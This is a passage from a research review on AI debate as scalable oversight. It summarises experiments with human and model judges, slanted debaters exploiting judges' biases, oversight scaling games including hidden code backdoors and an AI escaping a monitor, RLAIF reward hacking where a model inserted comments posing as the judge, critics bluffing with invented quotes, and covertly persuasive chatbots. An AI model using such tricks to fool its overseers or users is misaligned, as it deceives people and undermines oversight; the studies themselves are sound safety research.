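Most of the early experiments used questions about long stories. The debaters had read the story, but the judge had seen only part of it or none. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people write arguments for a right and a wrong answer to each question, and found that one or two turns of argument didn't make judges more accurate.

Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with longer debates, in which the debaters could quote the story and the judge could ask questions. Their judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. The researchers also found some evidence that more skilled arguers made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI models as debaters. Human judges got 88% of the questions right, compared with 60% for people who answered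 without reading the story or hearing any arguments.

A judge who can't see the story, though, lacks only the facts in it. Suppose the question is whether a character lied to her brother. A debater can quote the page where the character admits it, and the judge can understand that page as well as the debater can. The student with the canoe puzzle had all the facts but lacked the reasoning that leads from them to the answer, and no quotation could have supplied it.

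The software in these experiments also confirmed that quotations were genuine, so a simple fact could settle a dispute, much like the last step of the prime-counting game. Disputes about whether a plan is wise or a proof is sound may have no simple fact to settle them.

Carro and colleagues cite an argument by Zachary Kenton and colleagues that superhuman AI systems will probably surpass people in logic, creativity and knowledge at once. If so, the results with hidden stories cover only part of the problem. Accuracy figures also don't show whether the judges knew which of their verdicts were wrong.

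### Keeping right answers

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on claims about COVID-19. They recorded what the judges thought beforehand, which is necessary to see what a debate changes. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the pandemic and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

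Each judge read a claim, such as "homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks", and said whether she thought it was true and how confident she was. She then spent three rounds questioning either one consultant or two opposing debaters, and answered again. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the consultant and the debaters, and could cite scientific sources that the judge didn't have.

Carro and colleagues chose less familiar subjects, such as nuclear fusion, supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total, each of whom took part in a single debate or consultancy. The judges chose between two statements, one true and one false. In one case, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded research into them and concluded that they weren't viable.

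Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with no hidden text to quote from. The truthful debater mentioned that Concorde had begun carrying passengers in 1976. Its opponent argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist.

| Subject and procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
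| Science and technology, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Much of debate's advantage came from judges keeping right answers they already had. Judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 corrected a wrong answer in about 15% of sessions under both debate and consultancy, but they abandoned a right answer in 22.9% of consultancies and only 8.6% of debates. Sceptical judges did about equally well under both procedures.

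The science experiments showed a similar pattern. Of the 38 people who had the right answer before a debate, only 4 switched to the wrong one, while 19 of the 54 who had the wrong answer corrected it. In the consultancies, 18 of the 41 people who started with the right answer gave it up, and 16 of the 39 who started with the wrong answer corrected it.

People who have the right answer and hear a good argument against it need a reason to keep their answer, and an opposing debater can give them one. This seems to matter most for people who were unsure at first. When judges of the COVID-19 claims started with the right answer but were less than 40% confident in it, they abandoned it in 40.7% of consultancies and 11.8% of debates.

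The consultant in the COVID-19 experiment defended true answers more successfully than false ones. According to Rahman and colleagues' results, it won about 84% of the time when its answer was true and 63% when it was false. Despite this truth advantage of 21 points, judges were right only about 60% of the time with the consultant, compared with 61% without help.

Both comparisons between debate and consultancy have weaknesses. Rahman and colleagues ran all the consultancies first, then invited 51 of the 68 judges to the debates, choosing those who had engaged most thoughtfully and explained themselves best. These judges were only slightly more accurate before the debates than the whole group had been before the consultancies, but they had more practice and may have been better at using what they heard. The rise in accuracy during the debates is therefore stronger evidence than the gap between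 debate and consultancy.

Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by using different people for each procedure. But their debate judges happened to start ten points lower than their consultancy judges, which left more wrong answers to correct. With only 92 debate judges, their final score of 57.6% is also not clearly better than chance. And the researchers wrote the statements themselves, without asking experts in each field to check them.

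Debate also didn't fully overcome mistaken beliefs. Before each debate, Carro and colleagues asked a general question about the topic, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. People who got this wrong were right about the more specific statement 20% of the time before the debate and 44% afterwards, which is a large improvement but still worse than guessing.

### What happens to confidence

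Murphy's way of splitting the Brier score shows why the scores in the COVID-19 experiment improved over a debate and worsened over a consultancy.

| | Brier score | Part due to accuracy (O) | Part due to confidence (C − R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 0.272 | 0.233 | 0.039 |
| After debate | 0.231 | 0.210 | 0.021 |
| Before consultancy | 0.266 | 0.237 | 0.029 |
| After consultancy | 0.335 | 0.240 | 0.095 |

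Debate improved the judges' accuracy and the reliability of their confidence by similar amounts. Consultancy barely changed accuracy, but it made the judges' confidence a much worse guide to which verdicts to trust. A developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the consultant had done no harm.

Even after a debate, the judges would have scored slightly better by saying "70%" every time. They were most overconfident when they felt more than 80% sure.

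The confidence scale may have made all four scores look worse than they should. It ran from 0 to 100, although a guess between "true" and "false" is right half the time. A judge who chose 10 to mean that she was guessing would be scored as almost certain that her answer was wrong. But this can't easily explain why the scores moved in opposite directions.

Carro and colleagues also found that people became more confident after hearing a single arguer than after hearing two opposing ones. In consultancies, which have one arguer, average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, while accuracy fell slightly. In debates, confidence rose from 58% to 68%, and accuracy rose too.

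After a debate, judges' more confident verdicts were more often right. Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts from several of their experiments and found that 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those given with at least 85% confidence. Only 28% of the verdicts were that confident, so a developer who kept just those would have about 276 out of every 1,000, and about 69 of them would still be wrong.

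### Asking several judges

The theory of judge error suggests using juries, provided that their members don't all make the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting 216 people into groups of three who had read the same debate and counting their individual verdicts as votes. Group members never met. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When the researchers gave more weight to confident votes, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%.

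These groups improved by 19 points, while the individual verdicts behind the votes improved by only 13. That is because voting magnifies whichever way the judges already lean. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, the majority is right

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%

of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right 42.5% of the time, so a vote makes matters worse. In the groups where most people had started with a mistaken general belief about the topic, the majority was still wrong 58% of the time after the debate.

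Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer for only two more of the 72 groups than a simple majority did, so it may not be any better.

Discussing a debate with other people didn't make judges more accurate. In another of their experiments, 127 people gave a verdict on a debate and then discussed it online in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. During the discussion, six people corrected a wrong answer and seven gave up a right one, but participants' average confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

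Groups do much better on reasoning puzzles like the one about Paul, Linda and Patrick, where one person who sees the answer can prove it to the others. Nobody in these discussions could prove whether the United States had banned supersonic flights. The participants had all read the same debate and had been told not to look anything up, so they could share little besides their opinions.

Carro and colleagues also had individual judges chat with two AI models, one arguing for each side, without telling the judges that they were talking to AI. The judges' accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, which could have been chance, and their confidence rose from 71% to 76%. In some panels made up entirely of copies of one AI model, outnumbered members gave in to the majority more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The experiments with people did not show this pattern.

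### Slanted debates

Debaters trained to win might learn presentation tricks that please judges without strengthening the case. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tricks work on people.

The researchers used four short detective stories, including one about a diamond necklace that disappears during a party. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had been most inclined to blame. The judges read the debate but not the story.

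In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used one of four slanted styles of presentation, each meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, such as a tendency to mistake a longer answer for a better one. The slanted side was telling the truth in half of these debates. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents if they picked the real culprit.

When the first speaker used a slanted style, 66.9% of judges sided with the first speaker, compared with 49.7% when the second speaker used one. The average shift towards the slanted side was half of this difference, or 8.6 percentage points, and the researchers gave a plausible range of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The four styles had similar effects, but too few judges saw each one to show that any single style worked.

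Liu and colleagues first tested the slanted debates on six AI models and kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the slanted side and none moved away. Untested tricks might therefore work less well. The result is just as relevant to training, because a debater that learns from its wins would also keep the tricks that worked.

A more serious limitation is that the other debater never got to respond to the slant. To keep everything else the same, the researchers rewrote only the slanted side's speeches and left the opponent's unchanged. In a real debate, the opponent could point out that a long speech contained very little or that a conclusion didn't follow. We therefore know that presentation can sway judges, but not how much it would sway them if the opponent noticed the slant and responded to it.

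The slant didn't make the judges less accurate overall, because it helped true and false accusations equally. The judges were right a little over 51% of the time whether or not the debate was slanted. This is a worse result for debate than the 8.6-point shift, because even in ordinary debates they did no better than a coin toss.

### Who speaks first

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the debates without slant, the figures were 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues conclude that speaking first is a substantial advantage.

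But the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the difference could also arise because the second pair was harder. To separate the effects of order and difficulty, researchers would need to show each debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did with theirs.

The judges' accuracy varied a lot between stories. Among those who explained their verdicts, it ranged from 72% for a story about a missing quarterback to 29% for one about a missing briefcase. In the necklace story, the best clue was the marks a guest's high heels had left in the carpet. Of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence like this, 29 were right. Only four of the other 16 were right, and many of the rest had focused on an innocent colonel's large pockets, which seemed a good place to hide a necklace.

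Telling judges to concentrate on physical evidence may not always help. In the quarterback story, people who concentrated on it were right 63% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. What helped in the necklace story was finding the clue that settled the matter, and there is no general rule for identifying that clue.

### Whether judges noticed the slant

After giving their verdicts, the judges rated how noticeable any biased debating had been. The researchers defined bias as features of style or reasoning that might sway a judge, not just having a position to defend. Judges who had noticed any bias then said which side seemed more biased. In the slanted debates, 88 of 297 judges (30%) named the correct side.

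This sizeable minority may have been guessing, because people often reported bias where there was none. In debates without any slant, 49% of judges reported bias, compared with 55% in slanted debates. If nobody could detect the slant, but 55% of judges reported bias anyway and picked a side at random, 27.6% of all judges would name the right side, which is almost the same as the actual result.

People who were purely guessing would probably score somewhat lower than that, because they could also answer "both about equally", "neither" or "not sure". Liu and colleagues don't report how many people named the wrong side, which would show how much of the 30% was guesswork. But probably far fewer than 30% of the judges really detected the slant, since only 11% identified both the right side and the style it was using.

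Of the judges who identified the slanted side, 48% had voted for it, compared with 63% of the others. Noticing the slant may have helped them resist it. But they answered this question after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had just rejected it. They were no more accurate than the other judges, which isn't surprising, since the slanted side was right half the time.

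Knowing about these tricks didn't seem to help either. People who said they were familiar with the style used in their debate sided with the slanted debater just as often as people who weren't.

### When confidence can be trusted

In the detective experiment, 107 of the 369 judges rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7, and they were right less than half the time. In the science experiments, the most confident judges were right 75% of the time. Each group made up a little over a quarter of the judges in its experiments, so the difference isn't just due to one research team setting a higher bar for confidence.

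The tasks probably explain most of it. In the science debates, the true side could point to facts that some judges may have recognised, such as Concorde's passenger service, while the false side had to deny them or explain them away. A judge who remembered Concorde had good reason to be confident. In the detective debates, both sides used the same facts and were told not to invent any. The debater accusing an innocent suspect only had to interpret the evidence differently, so judges had no false statement about the evidence to catch.

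The detective stories were also misleading, like the card and canoe puzzles, because the researchers had deliberately picked the innocent suspect who looked guiltiest. In a story where 71% of judges accuse the wrong person, those who find the case most obvious may well have been fooled.

Differences between the participants probably matter less. Both teams recruited people through the website Prolific. The judges in the science experiments all spoke English as their first language, while those in the detective experiment came from 35 countries and only had to be fluent. Some of them may have found the debates harder to follow, but that would more likely make them unsure than confidently wrong.

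If this is right, developers can use a judge's confidence to identify reliable verdicts on only some kinds of question, and the judge can't tell from how sure she feels which kind she is facing. Developers would first have to test confident judges on similar questions with known answers, and the hardest part may be deciding which questions are similar. A debate about whether an AI system's plan is safe could resemble the detective stories more than the science questions if both sides agree on the facts but disagree about what follows from them.

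### Judges who know which answer the AI prefers

The judges in these experiments couldn't tell which answer the AI would have chosen as correct, because the researchers had assigned the sides. Supervisors will often know or be able to guess, and they may know that the AI is usually right. Gabriel Recchia and colleagues examined this situation in *Confirmation bias*.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone first, then talked to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and answered again. They knew the chatbot was right most of the time but not always, and its answer was right for three of the four questions. Half the participants also began by reading one AI-written argument for each option, which amounts to a debate with no replies.

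People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the chatbot. They would have scored 75% by accepting the chatbot's own answers.

The arguments for both options made no clear difference to overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without. When the chatbot was wrong, people who had read the arguments moved less towards its answer. But their confidence was less reliable, with a worse Brier score (0.376 compared with 0.329). In the COVID-19 debates, confidence became more reliable when people heard both sides. The results may differ because neither argument here answered the other, so readers had two persuasive cases and no help in choosing between them.

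Recchia and colleagues also looked at 72 conversations in which people got the right answer although the chatbot was wrong at first. In 40 of them, people had caught the chatbot contradicting itself, worked out the answer from information it gave them, or both. In another 20, the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Questioning a stronger agent can therefore help people find the right answer, though a newer model might contradict itself less often than GPT-3.5 did.

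Simply trusting the AI is a harder baseline for debate to beat than consultancy. The consultants in these experiments were right half the time, so a judge who always agreed with them would score 50%. Suppose an AI system is right on 90 out of 100 questions, and a judge who hears a debate is right 70% of the time, whether or not the system is right. If her verdicts replaced the system's answers, she would correct seven of its ten mistakes but overrule 27 of its 90 right answers. Debate would be more useful where the system's good record doesn't apply, such as on questions where developers suspect that it has a reason to mislead them.

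Letting judges do their own research may not solve the problem. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people read long answers written by GPT-4 and could check them online. Some people also had guidance from GPT-4 on how to do so. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

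## Experiments in which a weaker AI model stands in for the human judge

Judging debates takes people a lot of time, so researchers often use an AI model as the judge instead. Carro and colleagues collected 507 verdicts from people and more than 75,000 from models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, running and judging 976 debates about computer programs cost about $58, not counting the cost of writing the programs. Using a model also lets researchers set the gap in ability between the debaters and the judge by choosing a weaker or stronger judge, and train debaters on many thousands of verdicts.

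### Consultants that choose their own answer

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used nine sets of questions on subjects from reading comprehension to mathematics and code. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. On every kind of task, judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy.

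Debate did less well when compared with letting the judge answer alone. It helped most judges when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see. On text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. It made the weakest judge less accurate, perhaps because that model couldn't follow the arguments. It also made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate, but that judge was no weaker than the debaters and had little to learn from them.

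Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant defend the answer it would have given on its own, instead of assigning it one, which is closer to how people use AI systems. That answer was right between 71% and 88% of the time, depending on the type of task. The consultant convinced judges about as easily when its answer was wrong as when it was right. A developer who used these verdicts as rewards would reinforce the consultant's mistakes along with its right answers.

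When an opponent was present, judges accepted right answers a little less often but rejected wrong ones much more often. Asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict didn't help, and often made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges then relied on their own reasoning and ignored the better reasoning they had been shown.

### How success falls as the gap grows

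Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight depends on the gap in ability. They used four games, each between an overseer and a model trying to get past it:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge hears two models argue for three rounds and has to pick the right answer.
- In Backdoor Code, the overseer has to spot a flaw that another model has hidden in a program.
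- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping from a fictional company, while a third model narrates what happens.

The researchers had models play each game against one another, both as overseer and as the model being overseen. From the results, they gave each model an Elo rating for each role in each game. They then compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

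In the main Debate experiment, models with higher general ratings were better judges, but they were no better at misleading judges. Engels and colleagues attribute this to the adversarial format. In Backdoor Code, the attackers gained more from general ability than the overseers did, because stronger models more often produced a hidden flaw that worked. But a working flaw was no harder to spot if a stronger model had written it.

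Engels and colleagues used these ratings to estimate how well a chain of supervision would work. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks an even stronger one, and every step has to succeed. If each of two steps succeeds 70% of the time, the chain succeeds 49% of the time. Adding steps narrows the gap between each model and the one it checks but creates more chances to fail, so the researchers calculated the best number of steps for each game.

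With a gap of 400 points in general rating, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. These chances generally fell further as the gap grew, with Debate settling at about 50%. The Debate figure is barely better than guessing, since a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, so their figures can't be compared directly with Debate's.

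The estimates for a 400-point gap are also based on the assumption that the trends continue in a straight line beyond the data, since the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart. The Debate trends came from only 20 questions in each of four sets, and in one set the judges hardly improved with general ability.

### Accepting wrong answers

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal (May 2026), looked at which mistakes weak judges make. A strong model answered a question and defended its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In debates, a copy of the strong model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the answer. The questions were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a model has to work out a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. The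 researchers could check every answer automatically.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Wrong verdicts, consultancy | Wrong verdicts, debate | Share of debate errors that accepted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 19.2% | 8.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 30.3% | 19.3% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 19.5% | 12.1% | 72% |
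| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 18.1% | 16.9% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | 23.6% | 22.4% | 67% |

Most of the judges' errors were endorsements of wrong answers, which is the model equivalent of a person failing to notice that they are being out-argued. The researchers tested five pairs of models under four procedures, including shorter versions of debate and consultancy. In 14 of the 20 combinations, such endorsements made up at least 70% of the errors.

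The imbalance is even greater than it looks, because most of the answers were right. Only about 26% of the programs Qwen3.5-122B wrote were wrong. In consultancies, its judge accepted about 61% of these wrong programs and rejected about 5% of the right ones. With a critic, it accepted about 33% of the wrong programs and still rejected about 5% of the right ones.

In the puzzles, judges often checked that an answer followed the strong model's rule without properly testing the rule itself. In one puzzle, Opus 4.6 claimed that the solution was made of four copies of the original grid, some of them mirrored. The judge, Opus 4.5, confirmed row by row that the answer fitted this pattern and accepted it. But one of the puzzle's own examples contradicted the pattern, and the answer had 165 wrong cells. At least 89% of the wrong answers accepted in the puzzles involved a judge adopting the strong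 model's rule without testing it properly. That figure comes from another AI model that read the transcripts, and nobody has compared its labels with a human reader's.

One-sided explanations made right answers easier for Opus 4.5 to recognise, but they also made wrong ones more convincing. When it saw only an answer, Opus 4.5 rejected a right one in 21.0% of all cases and accepted a wrong one in 16.0%. When Opus 4.6 also defended its answer, these figures changed to 2.5% and 27.7%.

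### When a critic helps

Debate clearly reduced errors for the three pairs at the top of the table but not for the other two. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the judge had little to gain from it. The critic's advantage at this task explained the difference between pairs better than general ability at solving the problems did.

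The judges in these two pairs also checked less for themselves when a critic was present. The judge gpt-oss-20B did some checking of its own in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancies, but in only 31% in debates. In one debate, the critic pointed out that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for 0, and accepted it with 99% confidence.

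Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at classifying answers and the judge checks what the critic says. This is plausible but not established, since it rests on only five pairs of models. It does fit another of their results. When they replaced Qwen3.5-35B with a judge as large as the debaters, most of debate's advantage disappeared, because the new judge did much better in consultancies and about the same in debates.

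The size of debate's advantage also depended on the judge's instructions, which were to distrust the strong model's defence and test the program for itself. With simpler instructions, the Qwen3.5-35B judge gave better verdicts in consultancies, which roughly halved debate's lead. The original instructions seem to have led it to invent bugs in working programs.

In *When does debate help a weak judge*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added mathematics problems and described the condition as a minimum level of ability the judge must reach. A reader commenting on the paper objected that its main measure, F1, could make debate look better merely because judges say "correct" more often in consultancies. The error rates in the table don't have this problem, and they also favour debate.

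The same reader also objected that a critic that is free to agree isn't really an opponent, and that the procedure sounded more like "a scaffolded grader" than a debate. This objection is harder to answer, because nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement rather than from later rebuttals. The experiments are therefore good evidence for getting a second opinion, but weaker evidence on whether a judge can follow a long dispute between two determined opponents.

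If people were judging AI systems much more capable than themselves, the critic would presumably be far better than they are at spotting wrong answers. Whether debate helped would then depend mostly on whether people could and did check the critic's objections.

### Training against a judge that can be fooled

In a small experiment reported in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues had a model make up to 20 attempts at each of ten programming questions and kept the one that did best with the judge. Picking from more attempts made the answers more likely to win but less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect.

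Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to win debates about texts and found that this made model judges more accurate. Training consultants to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy.

In August 2026, Zachary Kenton, Lili Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a larger test, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge's verdicts replace people's ratings as the reward. Developers can use it to train for qualities that no automatic test measures, such as whether code is easy to maintain.

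The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself and stayed the same throughout. The model being trained started out slightly worse than the judge but soon overtook it.

In the standard method, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted on it eight times. The reward was the share of votes in favour, so six votes out of eight gave a reward of 0.75. In debate training, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution, and the critic received the remainder, 0.25 in this example. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement, not for training.

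With the standard method, rewards kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model had learned to add comments to its solutions that were written as if by the judge or the critic. Such comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the model's accuracy didn't collapse. The best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the standard method and 77.3% for training with the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap:

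(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

Two percentage points is a modest gain. Avoiding the collapse matters more, because developers who don't have the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training.

These results depended on limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Other researchers found in 2026 that trained debaters can learn to exploit a judge.

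Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by not letting it reason before its verdict and limiting the verdict to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to bluff, inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the model answer the critic made the verdicts more reliable and brought the model's accuracy close to what it had been with the stronger judge. So rebuttals can help when a critic has learned to lie, even though they added little in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, where nobody had trained the critic to win.

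In another test, the researchers trained the critic using the correct answers. It learned to classify solutions accurately when that was its only task. But it improved only slowly when its reward depended on the judge reaching the right verdict, perhaps because the judge rarely changed its verdict or was inconsistent. A critic can therefore correctly identify an answer as wrong and still fail to convince a weaker judge.

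### Where people and models differ

Debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58% in the science experiments by Carro and colleagues, but most of the models that judged the same kind of debates didn't clearly improve:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
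| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were too large to attribute to chance. The very small Gemma-3-4B answered many questions correctly beforehand but did no better than random guessing afterwards. Two other small models also got worse, though less clearly. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate didn't clearly beat consultancy either. Sonnet's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy.

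Five of the six models in the table were still far more accurate than people after the debate, so this doesn't show that people are better judges than models. Those models' training data probably included the relevant facts, so most of their answers were already right, and a debate had more room to lower their accuracy than to raise it. The people knew much less and could learn something new from a debate.

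Carro and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by instructing models to hold a true or false belief about each topic. Accuracy then rose from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o, but it barely changed for the other three large models. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a false belief were right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards. But the models had instructions both to stay true to the belief and to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough. A model that keeps its belief may just be following the first instruction, so it's a poor substitute for a person who is sincerely mistaken.

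Developers mostly train models to answer questions, so judging a dispute may be an unfamiliar task for them. When the judge and debaters are similar models, they are also likely to share some blind spots, whereas a person may notice things that the models miss.

A judge is less likely to accept a wrong answer when an opponent argues against it, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to people. It appeared in several experiments with models, and people also did better with two opposing debaters than with one consultant. The numbers are much less likely to carry over. Nobody knows how a person would score on the rating scale Engels and colleagues used, or whether a person's judgement would fail at the same point as a model's.

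The particular tricks that work on a model judge won't carry over to people either. Few people would accept a solution because it contained a comment pretending to come from the judge. But a system trained on people's verdicts would learn whatever tricks work on people, as the reading and programming models did when their rewards imitated human approval. People can learn to recognise a trick that works every time on a model that is no longer being trained, though they can also get tired and stop checking.

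In practice, the final judge may be a model rather than a person. Kenton and colleagues suggest that developers may use each generation of models to judge the next. If so, their experiments would test the real procedure fairly directly. A developer could first use the method of Elasky and colleagues, on questions with known answers, to check whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

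## Evidence from systems in everyday use

Almost everyone in the experiments so far discussed a subject the researchers had picked. In daily life, people bring their own questions to AI systems, usually don't expect an argument, and may make a harmful decision if the system misleads them. Observing them can show whether people notice they are being out-argued when nothing has prompted them to look for it. But everyday conversations seldom have a right answer to score against, and often nobody asks the users what they noticed.

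### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, from November 2026, came close to combining everyday use with a proper comparison group. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 American voters, who could use it for whatever they liked and earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

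After four weeks, some people's chatbots received a secret instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot could raise the subject only when a conversation already touched on a topic like jobs, taxes or poverty, and then only once, in a sentence or two. Everyone else kept an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks. At the end, some people in this second group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

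The table compares both kinds of persuasion with no persuasion. The figures are in standard deviations, which measure a change relative to the usual spread of people's answers.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's side | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Rise in agreement that it was "trying to persuade" | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Rise in agreement that it felt biased | 0.12 | 1.28 |

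In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would have moved about 1% of people and the open conversation about 21%.

The ratings suggest that some people noticed the covert persuasion. General suspicion of chatbots can't explain the difference, because people with an ordinary chatbot answered the same questions. But ratings for "trying to persuade" were only 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference that was barely statistically significant. We also can't calculate a detection rate from it, because one person in eight could have given a rating one point higher, or a smaller number could have become certain. People with the covert chatbot trusted it about as much as the others trusted theirs and sent about as many messages, though they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

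Secrecy doesn't seem to have helped the chatbot much. The covert arguments were about a tenth as persuasive as the open conversation and about a twelfth as noticeable. The bookselling chatbots that hid their aim were also less influential and less noticeable, by similar proportions.

Most people saw little persuasion from the chatbot, so the small shift in their opinions is not good evidence that they recognized and resisted it. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who got at least one argument for the assigned side moved by 0.068 standard deviations, which is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People in the open conversation rated the chatbot as far more intent on persuading them and still moved much further,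 so noticing the attempt did not prevent persuasion.

To find out whether noticing persuasion protected anyone, researchers would have to give people the same arguments and vary only how easy it was to spot. The participants had also read a consent form saying that they might encounter persuasive information, so they had some warning.

### Why strong laboratory effects are hard to find elsewhere

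Researchers disagree about how much the laboratory results matter outside the laboratory. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out that a person has to receive a message and then accept it to be persuaded. Experiments guarantee the first step by paying people to have the conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that the bottleneck is getting people's attention. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter by chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by ordinary campaigning. The saving is small given that the chatbot conversation itself costs almost nothing.

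*Can AI persuade us?*, a more worried post on the University of Bath's policy blog, suggests that the main risk may come from the scale, speed and coordination of AI-generated messages, even if no single message is very persuasive. Velez and colleagues partly agree, since an effect as small as the one they found could still matter in a close election.

Lack of attention is probably not the whole explanation. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The passages about basic income may have been too short to persuade them, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

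An earlier test on the same platform supports this explanation. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions 0.17 standard deviations further towards its position than the balanced one did. The difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks and had almost disappeared by the final survey. Covert persuasion can therefore work, at least for a while, when the conversation is about the topic on which the chatbot is trying to change opinions.

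Neither problem would help a supervisor much, because her job is to read the AI system's arguments to the end, and those arguments are always about the question she has to decide. The large effects of open conversations in the laboratory are a better guide for scalable oversight than the small effect of a passing remark.

### Hidden AI accounts on Reddit

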